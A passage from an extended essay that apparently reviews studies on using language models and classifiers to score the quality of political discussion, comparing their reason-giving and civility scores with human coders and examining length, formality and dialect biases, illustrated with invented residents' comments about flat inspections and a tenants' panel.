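Cohn and colleagues found much the same with their tutoring transcripts. They gave the final codebook and 17 worked examples to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.755 to 0.781. They agreed with the labels the two human coders had settled on at only 0.524 to 0.597, and a newer Google model with maximum reasoning effort did no better, at 0.594. All three tended to diagnose a mistaken mathematical idea too readily. A company without human labels would have had good reason to trust the models because they agreed with one another.

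The models matched the settled labels about as well as the two coders had matched each other before they talked (0.588), so they did fine by that standard. But Cohn and colleagues dispute that the models' higher agreement with one another is evidence that their diagnoses are right.

Other studies suggest that the overlap between models is common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that judges of two kinds, from different vendors, made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with human labels. Shared training could explain this, but so could unwritten conventions among the human raters or disagreement between them. The data cannot separate these causes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of judges for Indian languages, found that a panel's average moves toward what the models have in common, which may not be what people value.

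### How C-DQI was validated

Besides measuring agreement, Shizgal and colleagues compared each codebook's scores with a separate rating, which they call a proxy for discourse quality. A seventh model, GPT-6-luna, read every run of three consecutive turns, 36,341 in all, and marked each as good or poor deliberation. A meeting's proxy score is the share of its runs marked good.

To check GPT-6-luna, two human coders rated 162 of these exchanges. They agreed on 148, for an alpha of 0.79. The researchers discarded the other 14 and used the 148 to choose among seven OpenAI model settings and then test the best one. On 50 exchanges held back for the test, GPT-6-luna matched the coders 82 per cent of the time. The coders had rated 36 of the 50 "poor", so a program that always answered "poor" would have matched them 72 per cent of the time. On the macro F1 score, which gives the rarer "good" exchanges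 equal weight, GPT-6-luna scored 77 per cent and such a program would have scored about 42.

Discarding the 14 exchanges on which the coders disagreed makes the model look slightly better than it is. Any answer on those exchanges matches one coder and contradicts the other, so including them would lower the expected agreement from 82 to about 79 per cent. The loss of information matters more. If the coders disagreed because they had different ideas of good deliberation, those were the only exchanges in the benchmark that could have revealed it.

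The instructions help to explain why the coders agreed so well. An exchange counts as good only if it is both respectful and reasoned, and eighteen clarifications follow. Coders must judge "only the manner of its presentation", except for blatant falsehoods, and must lean toward "poor" if a speaker asks a legitimate question cynically. Detailed rules like these improve agreement, and the alpha of 0.79 supports the view that coders often disagree because codebooks are vague. But the rules also decide disputed questions for the coders. Ms Farrell's remark that Mr Pryce would not keep a dog in her flat would probably make the exchange "poor" under these rules. Coders who thought she had made the best point of the evening would still have to rate it that way, so their alpha would be high even if they disagreed with the rating.

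The proxy therefore measures reasoned and polite talk, which is close to what the DQI and the top-down codebook measure. The top-down codebook had the highest correlation with it, at 0.66, and Shizgal and colleagues suggest that the human coders' idea of quality came from the academic literature. The bottom-up codebook from the Hebrew prompt had the highest agreement among models but tied for the lowest correlation with the proxy. These gaps are small for 100 meetings, but they don't support the idea that the codebook with the highest agreement among models is also the most valid. In all six correlations, both sets of scores come from models, and the researchers say future work needs a manual gold standard, among other things.

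### Keeping every coder's label

In perspectivism, a movement in natural language processing, researchers keep each coder's label and treat the differences as information. They may train a model to predict a particular coder's score for a text, or the distribution of a group's scores.

In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue for a perspectivist approach to argument quality, a field that overlaps with deliberative quality. They reviewed 103 datasets and found that only 24 included individual coders' labels, of which 14 seemed useful for this approach. For three datasets, researchers had excluded coders whose labels were inconsistent with their peers'. Romberg and colleagues object that this treats diversity as error and leaves an artificially uniform group.

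They then compared three groups who had rated the same 304 arguments from online debates on a scale from 1 to 3. For overall quality, alpha was 0.443 among experts, 0.233 among students and 0.140 among crowd workers. The experts had devised the rating scheme, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain their disagreement. When the researchers pooled experts and students, alpha fell to 0.126.

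They also calculated how far off a perfect model of one group's average ratings would be when tested on another group's ratings. Between experts and students, the average error would be 0.69 points, while a program that answered 2 every time could never be off by more than 1. The model would therefore look poor on the other group's labels even though it had learned its own group's judgments exactly.

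In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced moderators and a larger group of trained crowd workers whether online comments needed a moderator's attention, and why. They collected about 12 judgments on each of 225 comments from a civic participation site and a Reddit debating forum. Agreement among the five moderators was barely better than chance (alpha = 0.040). The moderators marked fewer than 30 per cent of comments as needing attention, while some crowd workers marked up to 90 per cent.

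Among the crowd workers, a coder's own ratings of a comment for qualities such as respect or misinformation explained 38 per cent of the variation in decisions about whether a moderator should step in. More than half of the remaining variation came from differences between coders, and only about 1 per cent from differences between comments. Age, education and other demographic characteristics explained little. Attitudes to moderation explained more, especially for comments in which one user corrects another or points out a possible breach of the rules. Coders who thought that good discussion depends on clear and fair moderation tended to leave such comments alone, while others saw them as moral policing and wanted a moderator to intervene.

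This is the best evidence in these studies of a real dispute, because the coders' values predict which side they take. But deciding whether to intervene is a different judgment from assigning a DQI score. It depends on what a site is for, and the five moderators came from different settings. Vecchi and colleagues conclude that models should help moderators decide, not replace them.

Romberg and colleagues admit that their comparison cannot separate legitimate differences from mistakes. If a coder was tired or clicked at random, keeping her labels preserves noise. Even when a minority's labels are sound, models may not learn them well. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for people who disagreed more with other coders, but not significantly larger errors for people who had labelled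 fewer texts. Unusual views may be harder to learn from other people's labels, or some coders who often disagreed may have been careless and therefore unpredictable. Either way, a platform that adopts perspectivism to protect minority views should check how well its model predicts them.

### A platform still has to decide

A practical objection to perspectivism is that a platform must act on one score. As Behrendt and colleagues note, some platforms highlight high-quality comments to encourage better ones, which requires a yes-or-no decision about each comment.

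A platform that needs a single decision can still wait until the last step to combine the labels. Suppose ten coders score two comments for justification. The first, a bland comment about parking, gets five 1s and five 2s. The second, Ms Farrell's, gets five 0s and five 3s. Both average 1.5, so a platform that stores only the average must treat them alike. A platform that keeps all ten scores can highlight any comment that at least a third of coders rate 3, or show both comments to a moderator with the reasons on each side. Either rule leads to a single decision, and either is a policy that users can inspect and criticise. Using a majority label is also a policy choice, but the researchers who collected the labels have already made it.

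A platform can send contested comments to a person only if there are not too many of them. The two coders in the Knesset study disagreed on about 9 per cent of exchanges, which a small team could review. If a platform's moderators disagreed as much as Vecchi and colleagues' five experts, few comments would be uncontested and a review queue would help little.

Few platforms can afford ten coders per comment, so some researchers use a panel of AI agents to find the contested cases. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), several agents judge the same post, each with a prompt that stresses a different concern, and the pattern of their disagreement helps decide whether to send the post to a moderator. Because all the agents run on the same model, the paper treats their disagreement as a sign that the decision depends on one's viewpoint, but doesn't claim that it reproduces the range of human values.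 It also warns that the agents may share blind spots. If every agent took Ms Farrell's remark about the dog as plain abuse, the panel would be unanimous and no moderator would see her comment.

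## Whether justification scores track the giving of reasons

Three residents write to the committee that heard Ms Farrell, all of them in favour of yearly inspections.

| Resident | Comment |
|---|---|
| Mrs Okafor | Inspect the flats every year, because inspectors would find the damp that puts children in hospital. |
| Mr Lyle | Inspect the flats every year, because mould dies once an inspector has photographed it. |
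| Mr Strand | It is of the utmost importance that the authority should give its full and immediate consideration to a comprehensive, city-wide programme of annual inspections of rented accommodation. |

A DQI coder would give both Mrs Okafor and Mr Lyle a 2 for level of justification, because each links one reason to a demand. Mr Strand gives no reason and would get a 0. Someone judging how good the reasons are would rate Mrs Okafor far above both men. A scorer that responded to length and formality would rate Mr Strand highest.

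A justification score might reflect the form of reason-giving, the quality of the reasons, or surface features of the prose. These tend to occur together in ordinary comments, so a model judge can match human coders fairly well even when its scores reflect the wrong one.

### Reasons in comments on the news

The broadest comparison of automated scores with hand coding is *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025). Coders labelled 3,862 YouTube and Twitter comments responding to American television news, from *60 Minutes* and *Hannity* to *The Daily Show*. They labelled each comment on four standards that the researchers trace to Habermas: interactivity (whether it responds to another user), diversity (whether it leans liberal or conservative), rationality and incivility. The researchers then compared these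 labels with more than 50 automated measures, including word lists, readability formulas, classifiers trained on the coded comments, and language models from OpenAI and Meta.

Precision is the share of the comments a measure flags as rational, for example, that the coders also called rational. Recall is the share of the coders' rational comments that the measure flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table gives F1 scores from the study's supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*. The language models, working from short prompts, scored 3,089 comments, and the conventional classifiers scored the other 773.

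| Label | Coders' alpha | Best conventional classifier | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Interactivity | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Liberal | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Conservative | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Rationality | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Stolwijk and colleagues conclude that newer methods generally beat older ones, but that the margin depends heavily on the concept. For incivility, the coders agreed on 84 per cent of comments, and Llama reproduced their labels well. Word lists did much worse, and the best of the six had an F1 of 0.59. When a list of swear words flagged a comment, it was right 89 per cent of the time, but it found only 19 per cent of the uncivil comments because most contained no swearing.

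Rationality was the hardest label for the coders and for both language models in the table, though the conventional classifiers did worse on political leaning. Coders looked for reasoning, background information and outside evidence, but too few comments contained outside evidence to test whether coders agreed about it. The coders agreed on 70 per cent of comments, but their agreement looks weaker after correcting for chance. Brennan and Prediger's kappa, which assumes coders would agree half the time by chance, is 0.41. Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for how rarely coders chose "rational", is 0.23.

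An alpha of 0.23 with 30 per cent disagreement implies an expected disagreement of 0.30 / 0.77, or 39 per cent. Coders would produce that figure if they said "rational" about 27 per cent of the time. In that case both said it for roughly 12 per cent of comments and they split on 30 per cent. When one coder called a comment rational, then, the other agreed only about 43 per cent of the time. (This assumes that the published figures describe a single yes-or-no code.)

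By the same calculation, a second coder scored against the first would get an F1 of about 0.43. That is close to Llama's 0.46, although the comments used to test the coders seem to have included a higher share of rational ones than the full sample. Llama therefore matched a human if agreement with coders is enough, but the coders agreed with each other so little that this proves little about whether they or Llama had recognised a reason.

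### How many comments contain reasons

Researchers often want to know how common reason-giving is on a forum, rather than whether a particular comment contains a reason. The coders called 548 of the 3,089 comments rational, or 18 per cent. The supplement does not list how many comments each model flagged, but precision and recall are enough to work it out. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.19, so it found about 0.19 × 548 = 104 of the coders' rational comments. Its precision was 0.80, so it flagged about 104 / 0.80 = 130 comments in all, or about 4 per cent of the sample.

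The next table repeats this calculation for each model. Precision and recall are for rationality.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Called rational | Called uncivil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | | | 18% | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, short prompt | 0.84 | 0.14 | 3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.80 | 0.19 | 4% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, short prompt | 0.66 | 0.15 | 4% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, short prompt | 0.66 | 0.36 | 10% | 64% |
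| Llama 3.1 70B, codebook prompts | 0.32 | 0.93 | 52% | 74% |

All of these models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The last two rows are still useful because they compare the same model under different instructions. Llama found reasons in a tenth of the comments with a short prompt, and in half of them with prompts that followed the coders' own codebook almost word for word. The F1 scores were 0.46 and 0.47, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would have thought the two prompts interchangeable.

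The wording probably explains much of the gap. The short prompt begins with the question of whether the comment provides "rational analysis", a high standard for a remark under a *Hannity* clip, and only then lists context, evidence and reasoning as things to look for. With the codebook, the researchers used a separate long prompt for each of these. If one yes was enough to make a comment rational, as the short prompt implies, the separate prompts gave each comment several chances to pass.

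Errors like these do less damage when a researcher only wants to compare forums. If coders called 10 per cent of comments rational on one forum and 30 per cent on another, Llama with the codebook prompts would label about 48 and 58 per cent rational, because it also flagged 43 per cent of the comments that coders had not called rational. GPT-4o would label about 3 and 6 per cent rational. Both models put the forums in the right order, but Llama's figure for the second forum is only about a fifth higher than its figure for the first, while the coders' figure is three times as high.

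Comparing two forums by their justification scores only works if the model makes the same mistakes on both. If people write full paragraphs on one forum and fragments on the other, a model that favours paragraphs could score the first forum higher even where human coders would find fewer reasons there.

### Length and formality

Length is somewhat associated with reason-giving. Oswald (2023), in *Public Discourse in Online Environments*, compared simple automated measures with hand coding on 1,442 Reddit comments about the 2020 wildfires in Australia and California. About half came from a forum that broadly accepts the scientific consensus on climate change and half from a forum for sceptics. Oswald scored every comment for argumentation, respect and reciprocity, using a scheme similar to the DQI, and a second coder checked 300 of them.

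Comment length correlated with hand-coded argumentation at 0.5. A regression on length, a toxicity score and the shape of the discussion thread explained about a third of the variation in argumentation, and length accounted for most of that. The best-argued comments tended to be long and low in toxicity. Thread depth, the number of successive replies, correlated with argumentation at only 0.1, although earlier researchers had used it as a sign of argumentation.

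A correlation of 0.5 is impressive for a measure as crude as length, but length is not much use for judging single comments. If both length and argumentation followed a bell curve, a comment from the longer half of a forum would be in the better-argued half two times in three, compared with one time in two by chance.

The correlation also has several possible causes. Giving a reason takes words, so longer comments have more room for one. Coders may give some credit for length itself. Or people with more schooling may write longer comments and also argue in the way that codebooks reward. Oswald raises this last possibility, warning that length, spelling and vocabulary probably reflect a writer's sophistication and therefore social background. Length is a good indicator of reason-giving only if the first explanation is right, and the correlation alone cannot show whether it is. To find out,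 a researcher would have to compare long and short comments that contain the same reasons.

Formality is a much weaker indicator of reason-giving than length. Stolwijk and colleagues tested three formulas that researchers might use as stand-ins for rationality. Of the 773 test comments, 19 per cent were rational, so flagging comments at random would give a precision of about 0.19. The Flesch-Kincaid readability formula, which depends on word and sentence length, had a precision of 0.24. Integrative complexity, a count of words that supposedly signal nuanced thinking, had 0.16. Language formality had 0.11, so the comments it flagged were less likely than average to contain reasons.

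The formality formula shows how this can happen. It adds the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and halves the result. The researchers counted any comment above 65 as formal, a level typical of scientific writing. A viewer's comment "Fake news network" consists of one adjective and two nouns, so it scores 100. Mr Strand's comment scores about 78. Mrs Okafor's is the only one of the three that gives a good reason, but it scores about 62 and misses the cut-off because she needs verbs to explain what inspectors would do.

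### Whether model judges reward polish

A language model uses far more information than parts of speech, so it need not make these mistakes. But it may have learned to associate good writing with good thinking. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that leading models do this, and that they agree with one another partly because they share this tendency.

In one study, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored texts that 32 language models had written for 100 tasks, ranging from fiction to finance. The judges' rankings of the 32 models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72. A city that used model judges to compare whole forums would be doing something closer to ranking the models, while a platform that used them to rank single comments would be relying on scores for individual texts.

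In one example, a pitch to investors proposed an after-school tutoring business in China, which had banned for-profit tutoring of that kind in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, praising its professional tone and confident projections. When each judge had to write down its knowledge of the subject and its possible biases before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

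A DQI coder might have made the same mistake as the judges. The pitch did give reasons, one of which rested on a false assumption, and DQI coders do not check facts. The example shows that a judge can get the quality of a reason wrong, as it would if it scored Mr Lyle and Mrs Okafor alike, but not that a judge will find reasons where there are none. Another of the researchers' examples is closer to Mr Strand's case. One writer model produced a polished outline instead of the story the task called for. Gemini gave it 9.7 for its handling of theme, while Claude gave it 3.0 because there was no story.

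Song and colleagues also rely on a more general result, that agreement fell when each judge brought its own knowledge to the task, from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by another. They infer that the earlier agreement was largely shallow. This does not quite follow, because the judges were by then also writing their own criteria, and judges who score different things will agree less. Giving them the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", raised agreement from about 0.24 to between 0.54 and 0.70. The researchers had no human ratings, so they do not claim to know which scores were more accurate. Their tasks were also writing assignments rather than political arguments.

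*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a cleaner test that separates length from merit. The researchers padded some responses with filler and cut others short, so that the longer version was more complete only in the second set. A judge that favoured length alone would choose the longer version in both sets, while one that recognised quality would choose the complete response over the truncated one but would not favour the padded version over the original.

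All five judges in the study could tell complete responses from truncated ones, but a judge that only counted words could do the same. The padded pairs are a better test of whether a judge favours length. On those, Claude slightly preferred the shorter text (−0.12, where 0 means no preference), and it chose the complete response in 96 per cent of the truncated pairs. At least one current family of models, then, does not reward length alone. However, filler is a crude form of polish, and the test did not cover a formal register like Mr Strand's.

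### Better prompts, and a narrower claim

Supporters of automated scoring reply, first, that the worst results come from old models and bare instructions. Good evidence supports this. Bosley's models made fewer errors overall once their prompts included speeches that experts had already scored. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared models' judgments of arguments from an online debate site with the results of a formal method based on which arguments attack or support others. With plain instructions, the models did best on short arguments and poorly on long ones. Adding worked examples and telling the models to reason step by step reduced the problem.

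Scoring of justification has improved less than scoring of most other categories. In Bosley's tests, more examples helped with it only for GPT-4o, and the six models that Shizgal and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other recent ones, hardly agreed on it. A better model's measured accuracy is also limited by the reliability of the labels it is tested on. If two coders call the same comment rational less than half the time, the model partly has to predict which coder saw which comment.

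The other answer is that the DQI is meant to score only form, because its designers limited it to what coders can observe. On this view, a judge that gives Mr Lyle a 2 has applied the index correctly, and complaints that models miss false premises are irrelevant.

This is a fair defence of the score, but not of every use of it. A researcher can use the score to report that members of one parliament link reasons to demands more often than members of another. But a "well argued" badge on Mr Lyle's comment is a claim about quality, which the DQI was not designed to support. The defence also does not apply to a judge that would reward Mr Strand's comment, which contains no reason, good or bad.

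The form of a reason is also harder to observe than the defence assumes. Mrs Okafor says "because", but many people leave the link between claim and reason unstated. The coders of the news comments were looking for something close to form, and they still disagreed on three comments in ten.

A researcher can find out what a judge responds to without settling any of this, by editing real comments and watching the scores.

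| Edit | A score that tracks form | A score that tracks quality | A score that tracks surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reason and pad the comment back to its old length and style | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Replace a good reason with a false one in the same words as far as possible | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |
| Keep the reason and put it in fewer, plainer words | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

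This test compares the judge's scores only with each other, so coders do not need to agree on the right score for any comment. The edited comments would be worth giving to human coders as well, since nobody has shown that Mr Strand does not affect their scores.

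## Whether civility scores track respect

A judge may mistake good manners for respect, just as it may mistake a formal letter for a well-argued one. Coders and model judges agree more about respect than about most other parts of deliberative quality, so respect looks like the safest of the automated scores, but they may be agreeing about manners. Researchers also use the word "civility" for at least two different things.

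### Politeness, civility and respect

In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) separated politeness, a matter of etiquette, from civility, which she defined as respect for "the collective traditions of democracy". On her account, a driver who cuts you off on the highway is rude but not necessarily uncivil, because he does no lasting harm to the common good. She tested the distinction on 268 messages from political newsgroups. Coders marked a message as impolite if it contained name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm, shouting in capitals or similar behaviour, and as uncivil if the writer threatened democracy or other people's rights, or stereotyped a social group.

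Of the 80 messages the coders found impolite, uncivil or both, 59 were impolite and 38 were uncivil. So 17 were both, and the other 21 uncivil messages were polite. One poster asked, without using a rude word, how gay people could think themselves equal and entitled to the same things as others. Another posted a carefully written manifesto for white supremacy. Papacharissi called this "impeccable incivility" and thought it more alarming than swearing. She also noticed that rude posters often apologised later in the thread, while uncivil posters never did.

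Rossini, in *Beyond Incivility*, makes nearly the same distinction as Papacharissi but uses "incivility" for bad manners. If deleting a vulgar word or an insult would make a comment civil without changing its substance, the comment was only uncivil. A comment is intolerant if its substance attacks people's rights or standing because of who they are. One of her examples is the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. An "uncivil" message in Papacharissi's codebook is therefore roughly an "intolerant" one in Rossini's, and the plainer words "rude" and "intolerant" can describe the two categories in both studies.

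Rossini's coders labelled 12,330 comments on Brazilian news stories. They rated 37.8 per cent as rude and 7.8 per cent as intolerant, and 48 per cent of the intolerant comments were not rude. A classifier that detected rudeness perfectly would flag about 4,660 of these comments. About 500 of those would be intolerant, and the classifier would miss the other 460 or so intolerant comments. Of the comments it flagged, 10.8 per cent would be intolerant, compared with 7.8 per cent if comments were flagged at random.

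How much rudeness and intolerance overlap depends on the texts. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) built on Rossini's definitions to label 2,030 memes from a hate-detection benchmark. The kappas in the table were calculated from the published percentages and measure how well a perfect detector of rudeness would detect intolerance.

| Texts | Rude | Intolerant | Intolerant texts that were polite | Kappa |
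|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages (Papacharissi) | 22% | 14% | 55% | 0.21 |
| News comments (Rossini) | 38% | 8% | 48% | 0.06 |
| Memes (Herrmann and colleagues) | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.61 |

A team that checked its classifier on the memes could reasonably conclude that rudeness is a decent proxy for intolerance, but on the Brazilian comments that proxy would be almost useless.

Rudeness may even go with giving reasons, which deliberative theorists want. In Rossini's data, the odds that a comment justified its opinion were about 61 per cent higher if it was rude. Length may explain part of this, since a long comment has more room for both reasons and rudeness. In a later study, *More Than Just Shouting*, Rossini (2021) found that much of the vitriol was aimed at politicians and came with justified opinions.

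### What a toxicity score measures

Instead of using either codebook, many automated studies measure civility with a toxicity score, which *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes as common practice. The best-known score comes from Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

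The toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten readers would call the comment toxic. According to *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025), the training data include comments from Wikipedia talk pages and the *New York Times*, each labelled by three to ten crowd workers.

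DQI coders look instead at how a speaker treats groups, demands and counterarguments. Steenbergen and colleagues included all three because they regard respect as a precondition for serious listening. Respect toward groups means acknowledging their needs and rights, and people cannot weigh alternatives without respecting counterarguments.

A toxicity score misses much of what respect involves. In the 1998 Commons debate, the Conservative Robert Syms asked Labour's Jane Griffiths whether the position of women had improved over the previous twenty years. She replied that if he saw reason for complacency, she did not agree with him. Steenbergen and colleagues use the exchange to illustrate their lowest code for counterarguments, because she never addressed his point. Her sentence is not rude, and a classifier that scores it alone cannot detect that she left his point unanswered.

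A low toxicity score also shows only that a message is inoffensive. DQI coders distinguish a speaker who values an opponent's argument from one who only mentions it, but both would have toxicity scores near zero. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment on partisan discussion in which Perspective flagged fewer than 5 per cent of messages in every condition. Toxicity was only weakly correlated with the six other features of discussion quality in the study. The flags alone would not show how respectfully people treated each other in the remaining messages.

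Civility scores can also miss sarcasm. When Margaret Hodge complained that the previous government had put a man in charge of women's issues, Bernard Jenkin asked whether abolishing "woman-free zones" should mean creating "man-free zones". DQI coders treated this as disrespect toward her demand. Language models might do better here than older classifiers, but Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, that models label politeness and toxicity reliably but still struggle with irony.

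Perspective offers separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, which researchers could use to tell some of these targets apart. The study of political discourse that called toxicity scoring common practice used only the overall score.

### Two comments about a tenants' panel

Suppose the council sets up a tenants' panel to oversee the inspections. Ms Farrell proposes that the refugee families in her block should have votes on it, because they live with the same damp as everyone else. Mr Ames writes:

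> I thank Ms Farrell for a generous proposal, and she is quite right about the damp. I would only suggest, with regret, that people from such places do not have the judgment to vote on these matters, and that the rest of us should decide for them.

Ms Reid replies:

> That's bullshit. Those families keep the cleanest stairwell in the block and pay the same bloody rent as you. The panel decides what happens to their homes, so they get a vote.

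| Measure | Mr Ames | Ms Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Papacharissi's codebook | Polite, uncivil | Impolite, civil |
| Rossini's codebook | Civil, intolerant | Uncivil, tolerant |
| DQI: respect toward groups (0–2) | 0 | 2 |
| DQI: respect toward demands (0–2) | 2 | 0 |
| DQI: respect toward counterarguments (0–3) | 3 | 1 |
| Toxicity score | Probably low | Probably high |

Papacharissi's and Rossini's coders would both flag Mr Ames. Ms Reid would probably get the higher toxicity score, although Perspective's identity-attack score might reflect some of his contempt.

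The DQI falls in between, though it does less well than its defenders might expect. Only its scale for respect toward groups puts Ms Reid ahead. Mr Ames gets full marks on the other two because he praises the proposal and concedes the point about the damp. If a researcher adds up all three scales, he beats her 5 to 3. If he also called the families charming, that one remark would raise his score for groups to 2 and his total to 7 out of 7, even though he argues that they should have no vote. Of these three scales, the total that Steenbergen and colleagues calculated for the Commons debate included only respect toward groups. This keeps his other two scores from putting him ahead, but calling the families charming would still raise his score.

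Model judges can avoid this mistake because their instructions can cover substance. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) has a model rate politicians' tweets from 0 to 3. In its prompt, "This is crap" is an example of a 1, derogatory language about immigrants scores at least a 2, and a call for exclusion scores a 3. A model that followed the prompt would put Mr Ames at 2 or 3 and Ms Reid at 1 or perhaps 2, which is the right order. But manners and intolerance share one scale, so a rise in a parliament's average does not show whether its members have become more sarcastic or have started calling for people's exclusion.

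It is harder to say whether models can recognise polite intolerance. Herrmann and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, with no special training, to pick out intolerant memes. It was right 81 per cent of the time, missed 16 per cent of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 21 per cent of the others. By the proportions in the full set, a classifier that flagged every rude meme and nothing else would have the same accuracy and error rates. GPT-5.1 was not doing exactly that, since it matched the labels for rudeness only 74 per cent of the time. But these figures don't show whether it can recognise polite intolerance. That would require its error rate on the 6 per cent of memes that were both intolerant and polite.

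### Dialect and identity terms

Toxicity scores can also depend on who seems to be speaking, or about whom. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies that found this. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect became less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels. A 2021 study found that many prominent drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

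Merely mentioning a group sometimes raised a comment's toxicity score. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports an early test in which "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32 per cent for toxicity, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3 per cent. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. In a debate about refugees, that bias would penalise people who speak as refugees.

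Newer tests show the same problem in later classifiers. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a popular open classifier, toxic-bert, on texts in African American and Standard American English. The African American English texts scored 1.8 times higher for toxicity on average, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". The number of people this would silence depends on the threshold a platform sets. Ghimire argues that a seemingly neutral threshold causes more of the harm than the score does.

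Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested language models on a harder case, slurs that members of the insulted group have reclaimed to express friendship or pride. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author belonged to the group. Chance and Chang tested four general models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems, with Perspective for comparison.

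Agreement between the systems and the majority of annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every value was negative and the highest was 0.04. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every post as reclaimed would have been 59 per cent accurate. Only two systems beat that, both after the researchers had added definitions to the prompt. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so the test is a little unfair to it. The general models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

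Adding definitions helped some systems, though not always by making them better at telling reclaimed language from abuse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy exempted reclaimed language. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so more real abuse would get through.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual models, on sentences in eleven languages. They checked whether each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones that look similar. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script.

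None of these studies asked a model to apply the DQI's respect scales to a public meeting. A model judge may well have the same bias, because *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that the reward models developers use to train chatbots often give lower scores to texts in African American Language. A city could check whether a judge's respect scores depend on the speaker's dialect by giving it the same contribution in two dialects, with the same demand and the same reply to an opponent.

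### Why people and models agree about manners

Coders agree closely about respect partly because insults and compliments are easier to spot than unstated reasons. The DQI's default code of 1 for respect toward groups and demands also helps, since most coders will notice when a speaker says nothing explicitly positive or negative about them.

Scorers probably also agree partly because they learned from similar sources. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores correlate at 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open classifier, and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool. Detoxify was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, which built Perspective, so the higher figure is hardly independent confirmation. People also grow up with much the same rules of politeness, and language models are trained on a great deal of their writing. Two judges who identified rudeness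 perfectly would have a kappa of 1 with each other, but 0.06 with Rossini's labels for intolerance.

There is evidence against this explanation. Herrmann and colleagues' two expert annotators agreed about as well on intolerance (0.78) as on rudeness (0.77), though a calibration session and a second round on disputed memes may have helped. A third annotator, trained but not an expert, agreed with them at only 0.37 to 0.42 on both. So people can learn to score substance reliably, at least in memes that are mostly either both rude and intolerant or neither. To check whether its coders are scoring respect, a team could report kappa separately for comments like Mr Ames's and Ms Reid's, which are polite but disrespectful or rude but respectful.

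### The case for a narrow civility score

An organiser might reply that she scores civility to keep people in the discussion, not to measure respect, because rude people drive others out. *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024) supports her, and cites earlier research in which uncivil comments made people less willing to read more on the same issue. In panel surveys, people who reported seeing more incivility or hate speech also unfriended others more often. Papacharissi mentions a newsgroup on Indian politics where flaming often deterred people from joining in.

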